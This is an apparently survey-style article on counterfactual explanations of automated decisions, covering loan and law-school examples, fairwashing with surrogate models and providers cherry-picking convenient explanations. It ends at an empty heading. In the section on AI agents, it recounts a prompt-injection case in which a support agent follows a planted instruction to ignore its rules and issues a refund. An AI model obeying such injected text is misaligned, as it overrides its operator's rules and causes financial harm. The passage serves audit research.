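# Rationalisation in counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, and the audit safeguards against it

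## Counterfactual explanations and their use in audits

A counterfactual explanation states that a decision would have been different if specified inputs, or a specified step, had been different. Banks, employers and public bodies now automate many decisions partly or wholly, and counterfactual explanations have become a standard way to explain these decisions to the people they affect. Several such explanations can be true of the same decision, so whoever supplies one can rationalise, choosing an explanation that supports a conclusion already reached. One safeguard is replay, in which an auditor reruns the recorded decision with the stated change and checks whether the output changes.

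The usual example of a counterfactual explanation is a refused loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and told that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. More generally, the paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had been different and all the others had remained constant. Because the explanation refers to facts about the applicant, the bank can give it without disclosing how its model works. Much depends on the condition that all the other variables remain constant.

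### The search objective

A program has to search for the counterfactual, because nobody can read it off a model of any size. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' first-year grades had 941 adjustable weights. Training a network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input. Write $x$ for the original case, $x'$ for the altered one, $f$ for the model and $y'$ for the output the applicant would have liked. The objective is

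$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term is zero when the altered case gets the wanted output, and it grows as the output moves further from that target. The term $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared term relative to that distance. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, since the search can get stuck at a local optimum, and different starting points may lead to different counterfactuals.

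Much depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes feature by feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a value and the feature's median in the data:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The division makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely from person to person, and summing absolute differences tends to leave most features unchanged. One of the law students had a grade-point average of 3.1, an entrance-test score of 39 and a predicted grade a little above average. The search looked for changes that would make the prediction exactly average. With plain squared distance, it returned a grade-point average of 1.5 and a test score of 38.4. With the weighted distance, for the same student and network, it returned a test score of 34 and left the grade-point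 average unchanged.

### Four measures of quality

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. A toy example from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates all four. A lender grants a loan when salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. It refuses an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, because the total is only $200,000.

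- Validity is whether the altered case really gets the other output. A balance of $30,000 is valid, because it lifts the total to exactly $225,000; a balance of $28,000 is not.
- Proximity is the distance between the altered case and the real one. The valid balance is $5,000 away from the truth, whereas a salary of $100,000, which is also valid, is $25,000 away.
- Sparsity is the number of features that differ. Raising the balance alone changes one feature; a salary of $85,000 with a balance of $28,000 changes two.
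- Plausibility is whether the altered case resembles cases that occur in the data. An applicant with no salary and $45,000 in the bank passes the lender's test, but few applicants look like that. (One of the plain-distance searches on the law students returned a grade-point average of −1.6.)

These aims conflict with one another. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, ran 14 search methods on 18 datasets under the same conditions, and no method was best on every measure. Among the methods that explain single decisions, CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, while DiCE changed the fewest features but was only middling on plausibility. Methods can also fail on validity. AReS, which looks for one change to apply to a whole population, flipped the output in only 17% of cases on a census dataset.

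Counterfactual explanations that score well on standard measures are not necessarily ones that people find good. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven such measures, including sparsity and proximity, with ratings that 167 people gave to 85 counterfactuals. The correlations were generally weak and varied by dataset. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so modest ones may well exist, but the measures are poor substitutes for human judgement. They are even worse as a test of honesty, because they describe the altered case and not why a provider chose to present it.

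### What the system would do and what the world would do

The claim that the toy lender's applicant would have got the loan on a salary of $85,000 is false as a claim about the system. With that salary and her balance unchanged at $25,000, the total is $210,000, so the lender still refuses. But the claim is true about the world if, as Karimi and colleagues assume, people in her position save 30% of what they earn. Earning $10,000 more would then have added $3,000 to her balance, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000, which is enough for the loan.

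A system counterfactual describes what the system would output if some inputs changed and the rest stayed the same. A world counterfactual describes what would have happened if the person had acted differently, including any knock-on effects. People confuse the two because the same English sentence can express both. The usual search methods find only system counterfactuals, since world counterfactuals also need a causal model, which shows which facts influence which others. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation will in general produce the case it describes only if the changed features don't influence any of the others. If they do, the suggested change can be larger than necessary, such as $25,000 in extra salary when $10,000 would be enough. The change can also fail completely, as when a farming team moves its rice paddy uphill on a model's recommendation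 and finds the predicted yield no better because higher ground is colder.

A system counterfactual also holds only for one model at one date. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, point out that companies retrain their models, so an applicant can spend a year making the recommended change and still be refused under the new model. An auditor who tests the counterfactual on this year's version has not tested the decision the bank made last year.

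Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causal models out of their counterfactual explanations. Accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and the explanations were meant partly to help people check their own records for mistakes. If a clerk mistyped the balance, the salary is unaffected, so changing one entry at a time is the right test. This reasoning works well for audits of how the system treated the inputs it had, but it is much weaker for advice, because an applicant who acts on the advice also faces the knock-on effects of the change.

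### Counterfactuals about AI agents

Here, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools such as a database or a payment system and acting on the results. It has no fixed set of input features to vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists what an investigator can change at a given step instead: the agent's action, the result a tool returned, the message history up to that point, or the model used from then on. A document the agent opened would count as a tool result.

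Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and then sends the customer a polite reply. Two counterfactuals about this refund are whether it would have been paid if the message had lacked the planted instruction, and whether it would have been paid if the agent had decided otherwise after checking the order. Changing the step that called the refund tool would also have stopped the payment, but Shah argues that blaming that step is a mistake, since it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) changes the user's own request and examines what the agent would then have done and reported. The minimal repair in *CausalFlow* (2026) is the closest equivalent to the smallest change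 to a loan application. It is a small change to one step that turns a failed run into a successful one once the agent has redone everything after it.

Counterfactual tests are harder to apply to agents because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. A single re-run proves little, so Shah reports a distribution of outcomes for each change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed agent runs, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. It then runs five continuations from the agent's original action and subtracts their success rate. Without the subtraction, an investigator would credit the change with recoveries that would have happened anyway. On 62 failed runs, the highest-scoring of 13 models proposed changes that raised the success rate by 51.3 points. For five of the runs, no model found a single-action change that repaired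 the failure.

The system is also hard to separate from the world. If the agent takes a different step, its tools return different results, and those results are part of the world. Canale and Soulis can compute them because their agents work in a simulated retailer where fixed rules determine every response. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools and do not cover real tools with side effects. A counterfactual about an agent is therefore a claim about the agent together with whatever stood in for the world during the re-run.

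### Three uses and three parties

Counterfactuals serve as advice to the person affected by a decision, as grounds for contesting it and as evidence in an audit. Wachter and colleagues hoped that the same kind of statement could help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Later writers doubt that a single counterfactual can do all three.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that advising a person and helping them contest a decision often require different features. Advice is about what to do next and assumes that the decision was sound, so it needs features that the person can change. Someone contesting a past decision suspects an error, and often needs to know about features that the decision-maker had no right to use, such as race or sex, which people cannot easily change. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh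 (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of his age. He would have received the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had had $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The explanation about debt and income tells him how to qualify, but he needs the one about age to contest the refusal. If the bank sends only the advice about debt, what it tells him is true but omits the main factor in its decision.

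Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to overturn a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. His complaint depended on the claim that he would have got an interview with a better test result. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it had no bearing on the job. Huang and Grote therefore ask only that a counterfactual reveal a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

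Huang and Grote treat audits of a whole model as work for experts, with the burden of proof on the developers and the institutions that use it. In the law-school example, Wachter and colleagues reported counterfactuals for five students. The search changed the race of both Black students to white and left the race of the three white students unchanged. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depended on race, but one that leaves it unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies. For finding systematic bias, Wachter and colleagues prefer large-scale statistics to explanations of single decisions.

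Who supplies the explanation matters as much as what it is for. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the same insight, with settings such as a refused loan, where the provider is typically the company that built the system. Because the company can foresee that the recipient may use the explanation against it, it has an incentive to make the decision hard to contest, even when the law requires it to explain. An applicant who wants the refusal overturned, in turn, has reason to prefer the counterfactual that looks worst for the bank. An auditor wants to know what the system actually did, but often has to rely on the provider for access to the model and the records.

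Even when a provider has no motive to mislead, a counterfactual explanation may not describe how the system reached its decision, because it is computed afterwards. The search probes the finished model from outside and returns a case on the other side of the boundary between refusal and approval. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe the result as information about that boundary, which can help someone understand the decision without being the direct reason for it. Two models can work quite differently inside yet agree on every case near the applicant's, and they will then share the same nearby counterfactuals. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true internal reason for a decision, so even experts with full access could not find one. A similar problem arises with the toy lender, whose rule fits on one line. The applicant's total fell $25,000 short. Her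 balance and salary were both too low, and nothing in the rule makes either one the reason.

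## What separates a faithful counterfactual from a rationalising one

If a decision has no single true reason, a counterfactual cannot be faithful by naming one. An auditor can instead check whether the counterfactual is true of the system, how the provider chose it, and what the provider used it to argue. A faithful counterfactual passes all three checks. A rationalising one can also be true of the system, but it serves a conclusion already reached.

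### Three tests

The checks can be put as three questions.

- Validity: does the stated change flip the decision of the actual system, in the state it was in at the time?
- Selection: did the provider choose this counterfactual by a rule fixed before seeing the results?
- Inference: does the counterfactual support the conclusion that somebody draws from it?

These tests combine work by several groups. The validity test follows from Wachter and colleagues' definition, which keeps all other variables constant, and from Ferrario and Loi's point that a counterfactual holds only for one version of a model. The selection test comes from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which calls an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the procedure that governs the choice. The paper assumes that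 this procedure is sound and does not depend on the outcome. The inference test generalises Wachter and colleagues' warning about counterfactuals that leave race unchanged.

Each test requires different evidence. To check validity, an auditor has to run the system as it was, with the right model version and the original inputs. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) separates whether the surviving records make such a replay possible from whether the claim holds up when replayed, so a claim that nobody can replay has neither passed nor failed. To check selection, the auditor needs the history of the search, including the runs that the provider discarded. Access to the model does not provide this history. The auditor can often check the inference by hand, provided that somebody has written down the conclusion.

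### One refused applicant

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 50:

$$\text{score} = \text{income in thousands of euros} + 2 \times \text{years worked} + 10 \text{ if male}$$

A woman who earns €35,000 and has worked for three years scores 35 + 6 = 41, nine points short, so the lender refuses her. The table shows how three changes would affect her score. The last column gives the result for a second, imaginary lender that uses the same formula without the ten points for men.

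| Stated change | Lender's formula | Same formula without the sex term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41, refused | 41, refused |
| Two more years of work | 45, refused | 45, refused |
| €9,000 more income | 50, approved | 50, approved |
| Male instead of female | 51, approved | 41, refused |

"Two more years of work would have got you the loan" is false, because she would have needed four and a half more years. The explanation sounds reasonable, and the change moves her score in the right direction, but it fails on validity. Anyone who can run the formula can check this.

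"€9,000 more income would have got you the loan" is true, and it usefully tells her what the formula required. But suppose she complains of sex discrimination, and the lender answers that her sex played no part because she was €9,000 short. That answer is a rationalisation, because it draws a false conclusion from a true statement. A man with her income and work record scores 51 and gets the loan, so her sex did play a part.

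The last column shows why the inference fails. The claim about €9,000 is true of both the lender that rewards men and the lender that ignores sex, so it cannot help her work out which one she is dealing with. The two formulas give every woman the same score, so any counterfactual that leaves the applicant a woman is true of both lenders or of neither, and she would need one that changes the sex entry to tell them apart.

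Someone who claims that a feature made no difference needs to show that changing it leaves the output the same, which is the opposite of what a counterfactual explanation shows. Wachter and colleagues draw this contrast between their own approach and that of Kusner and colleagues, who count a decision as fair only if it would have stayed the same had the person been of a different race or sex.

Even that kind of evidence is limited when it concerns one person. Suppose a woman earns €30,000 and has worked for two years. She scores 34 and a man with the same record scores 44, so the lender refuses both. Her sex did not by itself decide the outcome, but the formula still favours men. If each earned €6,000 more, he would score 50 and get the loan, while she would score only 40. To show that the sex entry plays no part in the system, an auditor has to switch it across many records and check whether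 any decisions change. Even a formula with no sex entry can disadvantage women, for instance by rewarding unbroken years of work, if women in that population take more career breaks.

The first applicant can also claim too much. "If I had been male, I would have got the loan" is true, and it proves that the lender's formula made her outcome depend on her recorded sex. It does not prove that a lender without the bonus would have approved her, since the second lender also gives her 41. Wachter and colleagues also point out that the influence of a protected attribute does not by itself establish illegal discrimination, because circumstances may justify its use.

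### Why a fixed rule is not enough

A rule such as always reporting the counterfactual that changes the fewest features would not be enough to defend the lender's letter, because changing income and changing sex each alter one feature. An employee who breaks the tie after seeing both results can always choose income. Hinns and colleagues therefore treat the tie-breaking rule as part of the procedure that a provider has to specify.

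A lender could also fix a complete rule in advance and still mislead people with it. Suppose that, before scoring any applicants, it decides to report only changes that applicants can make. This rule is sensible for giving advice, and it selects the €9,000 and passes the selection test. But it keeps sex out of every letter whether or not the formula uses it, so readers can't infer anything about the formula from its absence. Hinns and colleagues leave the fairness of the chosen procedure outside their definition, so a lender with a slanted rule could satisfy it. The lender fails the inference test when it cites those letters as proof of equal treatment.

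Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticise this kind of rule. They argue that the fashion for feasible, actionable explanations can lead to what they call explanation hacking, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Their argument is persuasive for explanations used to contest a decision, but it seems too strong for those used as advice. The lender does nothing wrong by sending the €9,000 letter to an applicant who only wants to know what the lender would have required of her.

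The same sentence can be faithful in one letter and a rationalisation in another. Faithfulness therefore depends on how someone uses a counterfactual, so an auditor who only checks sentences against the model cannot fully assess it.

Selection also matters more for some conclusions than for others. If a campaign group tries a thousand changes before it finds one file where switching the sex entry flips the decision, the result is no weaker, because one valid example proves that the system can depend on sex. Selection is critical when the conclusion involves a comparison with unreported counterfactuals, as when a lender tells an applicant that her income was the main obstacle, or that €9,000 was the smallest change that would have helped.

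Bordt and colleagues raise a more basic objection to testing explanations. They argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases the explanation is redundant because the examiner would do better to test the decisions directly. In the example, an auditor with access to the formula can switch the sex entry on every file without reading the lender's letters. The objection is hard to answer for an audit of the whole system, but it is weaker when the complaint is about the letter itself, because finding out whether the lender misled this applicant requires comparing what it told her with what its system does.

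### Fairwashing and surrogate models

Researchers began using the word "rationalisation" in roughly this sense with *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019). *Fairwashing* defines its title term as promoting the false perception that a machine-learning model respects some ethical value. It focuses on surrogate models, which are simpler models built to imitate the real one and shown in its place as an explanation. In its hypothetical scenario, a company that fears a fairness audit builds a surrogate fairer than the model it actually uses and shows that to the auditor.

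They distinguish two versions of the problem. Model rationalisation means finding an understandable model that stands in for the whole system across a set of people, and that scores better than the system on some measure of fairness towards them. Outcome rationalisation does the same for a single decision, with a surrogate fitted to people who resemble the person concerned and with fairness measured among those neighbours. In the main experiments the measure of unfairness was the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

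$$\bigl|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\bigr|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $s$ marks the group, such as men or women. An unfairness of 0.13 means the rates differ by 13 percentage points.

The experiments used two datasets with known biases. Adult Income holds US census records from 1994 and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The ProPublica data cover criminal offenders in Florida and are used to predict who will reoffend within two years. For each dataset, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a model and looked for a surrogate that could be used to explain its decisions to a group of people suing over them. Among the surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness, they chose the one that agreed with the model most often. On Adult Income, this surrogate agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with 0.13 for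 the model. On the ProPublica data, the agreement was 74.8%, and the unfairness was 0.080, compared with 0.17.

FairML, an auditing tool that ranks features by their influence on predictions, ranked gender second in the Adult Income model but last in the surrogate. On the ProPublica data, race dropped from fifth place in the original model to thirteenth in the surrogate. An auditor who applied this respectable tool to the surrogate would therefore have been reassured about the original model without testing it.

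One of the two datasets makes a stronger case than the other. A surrogate that is wrong about the model for one person in four, as on the ProPublica data, would probably fail a comparison with the actual decisions. Agreement of 90.8% is much higher, but even that may guarantee little, as the lender's formula shows. Suppose 50 men and 50 women have identical incomes and work records, and 15 in each group reach the pass mark without any bonus. The ten extra points lift another ten men over the mark, so the lender approves 25 men and 15 women, a gap of 0.20 in approval rates. A surrogate that uses the same formula without the sex term approves 15 of each, so its gap is zero, yet it agrees with the lender on 90 people out of 100. The ten disagreements are all men who were approved because of the bonus. These are the only cases that matter to a discrimination claim, and the agreement rate hides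 them because it averages over everyone.

The same surrogate shows why the validity test has to refer to the actual system. If the refused woman's lawyer changes her sex to male in the surrogate, her score stays at 41, and the lender can report a properly computed result that being male would not have helped her. In the system that refused her, it would have helped. The claim about €9,000 is true of both systems, so a lawyer who checked only that claim would find nothing wrong with the surrogate.

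Aïvodji and colleagues also tested explanations for individual complaints. They took 2,634 women whom the Adult Income model had placed in the low-income class, which the experiment treated as a rejection, and among whose neighbours the model's unfairness exceeded 0.05. With the weakest pressure towards fairness, they found a surrogate that matched the model's decision for 92.9% of these women. With the strongest, they found one for every woman, and it showed no unfairness among her neighbours. Each surrogate had to match only the decision about that one woman. This is a weak requirement for an explanation, because a rule that rejects everybody would match every rejection and treat men and women exactly alike.

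In the 2019 experiments, surrogates matched the model's decisions slightly less often for people outside the suing group, so a company's explanation might start to fail as more people joined the complaint. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this possibility on four datasets. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness matched its decisions in more than 92% of cases on Adult Income and 96% on a bank's marketing records. The figure was 90% on credit-card defaults and 81% on the Florida reoffending data. Agreement remained comparable for people outside the group the surrogate was built to answer, and when the researchers swapped in a different model for the same task. A company that updates its system might therefore be able to keep using the same misleading explanation.

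They conclude that changes in agreement alone will not reliably reveal a misleading surrogate, and they suggest computing how fair or unfair a surrogate can look while still agreeing closely with the model. For the hundred applicants above, surrogates with 90% agreement can show a gap from zero to at least 0.20. An auditor who knew this would give little weight to a gap of zero.

Companies can also mislead auditors about fairness without a surrogate, by altering the sample of records they hand over. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tests several ways to do this. Statistical checks easily caught the methods that altered individual people's characteristics, whatever the size of the sample, though some subtler methods escaped detection on three of the datasets. On several datasets, a company generally could not raise the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable outcomes to 0.8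 without being detected. On one dataset, manipulation went unnoticed in samples of 10% of the records but was detected in samples of 20%. An auditor who can insist on more data therefore has a defence against this form of fairwashing, but more data of the same kind does little against a surrogate that generalises well.

### Faithful to the model, or supported by the data

A counterfactual can be true of the system and still describe a quirk that nothing in the data supports. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a model learned from past cases, and the model happens to approve women with three years' work who earn between €36,000 and €36,500, although its training data contains no such applicant. For the refused woman on €35,000, "€1,000 more" is a valid counterfactual and probably the closest one. She would naturally take it to mean that she should earn a little more, but the model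 would refuse her again at €37,000.

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified only if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model correctly classifies in the same class, without crossing the boundary between approval and refusal. The odd pocket of approvals around €36,000 has no such path out. The lender's original formula could not produce such a pocket, because all its approvals form a single connected region. Laugel and colleagues note that simple models such as logistic regression avoid the problem by design.

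The problem was common with more flexible models. Depending on the dataset and the type of model, between 29% and 81% of the cases studied had at least some unjustified counterfactuals nearby. On the same housing data, the figure was 63% for a random forest and 29% for a support vector machine. The highest figure, 81%, came from the ProPublica records, where on average 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

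Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on the cases where the risk was greatest. The share of justified results fell as low as 63% on a small dataset of iris flowers, but was between 94% and 98% on the ProPublica records. The pockets are therefore widespread, but the methods land in them less often than the first set of figures might suggest. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, a companion workshop paper by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), reports that 17.8% of counterfactuals had no connection to the data in a toy problem deliberately set up to create pockets. It also shows that a method can be stable, in the sense of giving similar people similar explanations, and still be wrong. For example, a lender that sent every refused applicant the same letter about income would be perfectly stable, even if income had nothing to do with the refusals.

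Support in the data matters to anyone who wants to rely on an explanation. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician, for whom an explanation with no basis in existing medical cases would be useless or even dangerous. An auditor, however, wants to find defects in the lender's model, such as the pocket around €36,000, and a search method that discarded every unsupported counterfactual would help to conceal them.

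*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) bases its approach on the difference between plausible and faithful counterfactuals. A counterfactual for a target class $y^+$ is plausible if it could have come from the true distribution of cases in that class, $p(x \mid y^+)$. It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned, $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Plausibility and faithfulness coincide only to the extent that the model has learned the true distribution.

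In one example, an image classifier recognises handwritten digits with more than 90% accuracy. Three methods each altered a picture of a nine until the classifier labelled it a seven with high confidence. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looked like an image distorted to fool the classifier, and only the third looked much like a seven. All three are valid because they changed the classifier's prediction to seven, so validity cannot show which of them best reflects what the classifier has learned. The realistic seven does not necessarily reflect it best, because REVISE, the method that produced it, relies on a second model that has learned what digits look like. The realism may come from that model rather than the classifier.

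Altmeyer and colleagues measured faithfulness by having each model generate examples of what it had learned about the target class, then taking the average distance from the counterfactual to those examples. They measured plausibility the same way, using real cases instead. On Californian housing data, with a set of ordinary neural networks, REVISE gave much more plausible counterfactuals than their own method, ECCCo (average distances of 0.58 and 1.94), but less faithful ones (3.96 and 3.69). With networks trained to learn the shape of the data as well as the labels, the two methods were nearly level on faithfulness (1.39 and 1.40) and much closer on plausibility (0.59 and 0.69). This fits the idea that when an explanation of a poorly trained model is realistic, the realism comes from something other than the model. But the differences in faithfulness are small, and on the digit images they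 were only a few thousandths. The results also depend on how distance is measured, and the faithfulness measure cannot be applied to decision trees because it needs a model with usable gradients.

For Altmeyer and colleagues, "faithful" has a narrower meaning than in the three tests and describes only how a counterfactual relates to the model. A lender could generate ten counterfactuals that are all faithful in this sense, send the applicant the one that leaves her sex unchanged, and cite it as proof of fair treatment.

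### Honest error and the question of intent

Many counterfactuals fail one of the tests without being rationalisations. An employee may run the search on last month's model by mistake. A method may return a counterfactual from one of the pockets that Laugel and colleagues describe, and the lender may pass it on in good faith. Advice can also undermine itself, as König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) argue in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. If many applicants follow the same recommendation, their behaviour changes the data, and the decision boundary may move when the lender refits its model. The lender would be at fault only if it had promised that its advice would still hold.

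It is less clear whether intent belongs in the definition of rationalisation. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a company that fears an audit, but their formal definitions don't mention motive and require only that the explanation be fairer than the model. A bank could therefore meet them by accident if it fitted a short list of rules for readability and sex dropped out because it added little accuracy. Hinns and colleagues' definition of cherry-picking likewise depends on an explanation's rank, not on why someone chose it.

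There are good reasons to leave intent out. An auditor can rarely observe it, and outputs are a poor guide to it. Hinns and colleagues found that the variation between random runs of a search often exceeded the effect of deliberate selection. The refused woman is equally misled whether or not anyone meant to mislead her. Intent may also be impossible to locate in an organisation, because several people can contribute to a misleading explanation without any of them meaning to deceive. For example, an engineer might adopt the rule of reporting only changes that people can make, because it produces helpful letters. Two years later, a lawyer who doesn't know about the rule might cite those letters as evidence that the lender ignores sex.

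But a definition that ignores why the provider chose the explanation would put the employee with the wrong model version in the same category as the company that tries surrogates until one looks fair. A lender that made an honest mistake can correct it and has no reason to repeat it, but one that selects explanations to suit itself has reason to look for a way around each new check.

Honest errors should also fall in both directions, so some should embarrass the provider. Suppose the lender claims to break ties between income and sex at random. Sex should then appear in about half of the letters where the two tie. If an auditor finds 20 such letters and all of them cite income, the probability of that under random choice is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. No single letter would be suspicious, but the pattern would show that the choice was not random. A forgotten software setting could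 have caused it as easily as a deliberate policy.

A workable definition can therefore leave out malice while keeping the link to a conclusion chosen beforehand. A counterfactual is a rationalisation if the provider would have withheld it, or kept searching, had it supported the opposite conclusion. The employee with the old model version was not rationalising, because he would have sent whatever the search returned. A manager who sincerely believes that the lender is fair, and discards every result about sex as a glitch, is rationalising. The definition also works for a language model that explains its own decision, where talk of malice would be out of place. The condition is itself a counterfactual about the provider, and the evidence for it is in discarded runs and the date on which the provider settled its rule.

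By this definition, the refused woman's lawyer may also be rationalising. She is sure that the lender discriminates, and she tries one change after another until she finds that a man with the same record would have got the loan. But her counterfactual is true, and it proves that the decision depended on her client's recorded sex. The lender has reason to check the claim because of her motive, but her motive doesn't justify dismissing it.

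## Choosing a convenient counterfactual among many valid ones

A lender that wants to keep sex out of a refusal letter can nearly always find another true counterfactual to use instead. The refused woman who scored 41 would have reached the pass mark of 50 if she had been male. She would also have reached it with €9,000 more income, with four and a half more years of work, with €5,000 more income and two more years of work, or with many other combinations of the two.

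### Where the alternatives come from

Which of these changes counts as the smallest depends on how distance is measured. If €1,000 and one year each count as one unit, the €9,000 change in income measures 9 and the change of four and a half years of work measures 4.5, so the change in years is smaller. Wachter and colleagues instead divide each change by the typical spread of that feature. If the typical spreads are €10,000 and two years, the income change measures 0.9 and the change in years measures 2.25, so the income change is smaller. Both measures are reasonable, and a lender that has not committed to either can use whichever gives the answer it prefers.

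A lender can also influence which counterfactuals are found by constraining the search. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) points out that the search method DiCE accepts a list of the features it may change. If the lender leaves sex off the list, no letter will mention it.

Many methods also involve chance. Hinns and colleagues describe the random version of DiCE, which replaces one of the applicant's values with a value from somebody else in the training data, then tries two values at a time, then three, and stops at the first altered case that the model approves. The program generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so a new seed can produce a different explanation. Other searches keep improving their answer until they reach a limit on time or steps, so changing that limit can also change the result.

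A provider can exploit the choice among valid counterfactuals without changing the model. Goethals and colleagues list three ways: switching to another explanation technique, changing the settings of the current one, and re-running a random method until it returns a counterfactual that suits the provider. Earlier in the process, the provider could also alter the training data, the model or the case under examination, but whoever writes the explanations may not have the authority to do that.

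Wachter and colleagues expected there to be many valid counterfactuals, and suggested that several different ones may often help a person more than the single closest one. For example, a loan applicant who cannot earn more may be able to borrow less. Having many counterfactuals becomes a problem when the provider sees them all but shows the applicant only one.

### How much the methods disagree

In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much choice a provider gains by switching methods. They trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, then ran ten counterfactual methods on 200 cases per model. They also generated two other kinds of explanation for comparison, bringing the total to 192,000 explanations.

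One case was a 26-year-old widow in the Adult Income data, whom the model classified as low-income. One method found no counterfactual for her. Two methods changed only her capital gains, from zero to $8,614. Two others changed her sex along with several other features, and four changed her race. Together the methods changed 13 of her 14 features, but no feature was changed by all of them. A provider who wanted to avoid mentioning race and sex could truthfully report only the change in capital gains.

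For each case, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of features that a provider could keep out of the explanation, because at least one method left them unchanged, and the share it could include, because at least one method changed them. On average, a provider could exclude 99.6% of features for both kinds of model, and include 62% for random forests and 63% for neural networks. Providers can therefore leave out a feature they don't want to mention much more easily than they can include one they do.

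The 99.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because counterfactuals usually change few features and so any one of them leaves most features out. On random forests, the sparsest of the ten methods changed about 16% of the features, so a provider using it alone could already avoid the other 84%. The average also gives equal weight to features that the model barely uses. A feature that dominates the model's decisions would be harder to avoid than the average suggests.

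DiCE and a method called SEDC both look for small changes, but on random forests SEDC left alone 71% of the features that DiCE changed. Methods that also try to produce realistic cases tend to change more features, which gives a provider more scope to include a particular feature. The choice of model made almost no difference, as the results for random forests and neural networks had a correlation above 99%. The dataset and the method mattered much more, and the provider usually chooses the method.

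### Reasons for preferring one explanation

Goethals and colleagues give a similar example from Australian credit data. For one refused applicant, SEDC changed only the entry for having a bank account, DiCE changed only the figure for other investments, and another method changed all 14 features. A bank that sells both accounts and investments might well prefer the explanation that promotes the product it would rather sell.

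Profit is one motive for choosing a particular counterfactual, along with avoiding liability and promoting beliefs. A rejected job applicant might learn that knowing Python would have secured an interview, and see an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. A healthcare provider could favour explanations that lead to expensive treatment, and an insurer those that lead to cheap treatment. A lender can choose a counterfactual according to the interest rate it leads to. A social platform could show each group of users explanations that appeal to their political views, to keep them on the site.

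A company may choose an explanation that limits its liability, either by making an unfair system look fair (fairwashing) or by shifting blame. After a crash, for example, the maker of a self-driving car could pick the explanation that points to human error over the one that points to a design flaw.

An organisation's beliefs can influence which explanations it chooses to give, which can affect public debate or the treatment of individuals. An organisation that favours strict immigration rules might have a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. It could publicise the explanations that mention language skills and leave out those that mention government support. A company could also give short, practical advice to the applicants it likes, while telling older people or people with health conditions to change things they cannot. The company's model may treat everyone alike, so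 an audit of its decisions would not find the discrimination, which is only in the advice.

These scenarios are hypothetical. Goethals and colleagues also mention a benevolent one, in which a provider withholds explanations that would reinforce stereotypes, though they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision. Such a provider would still choose explanations by the conclusions they support.

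### Cherry-picking and the ranking rule

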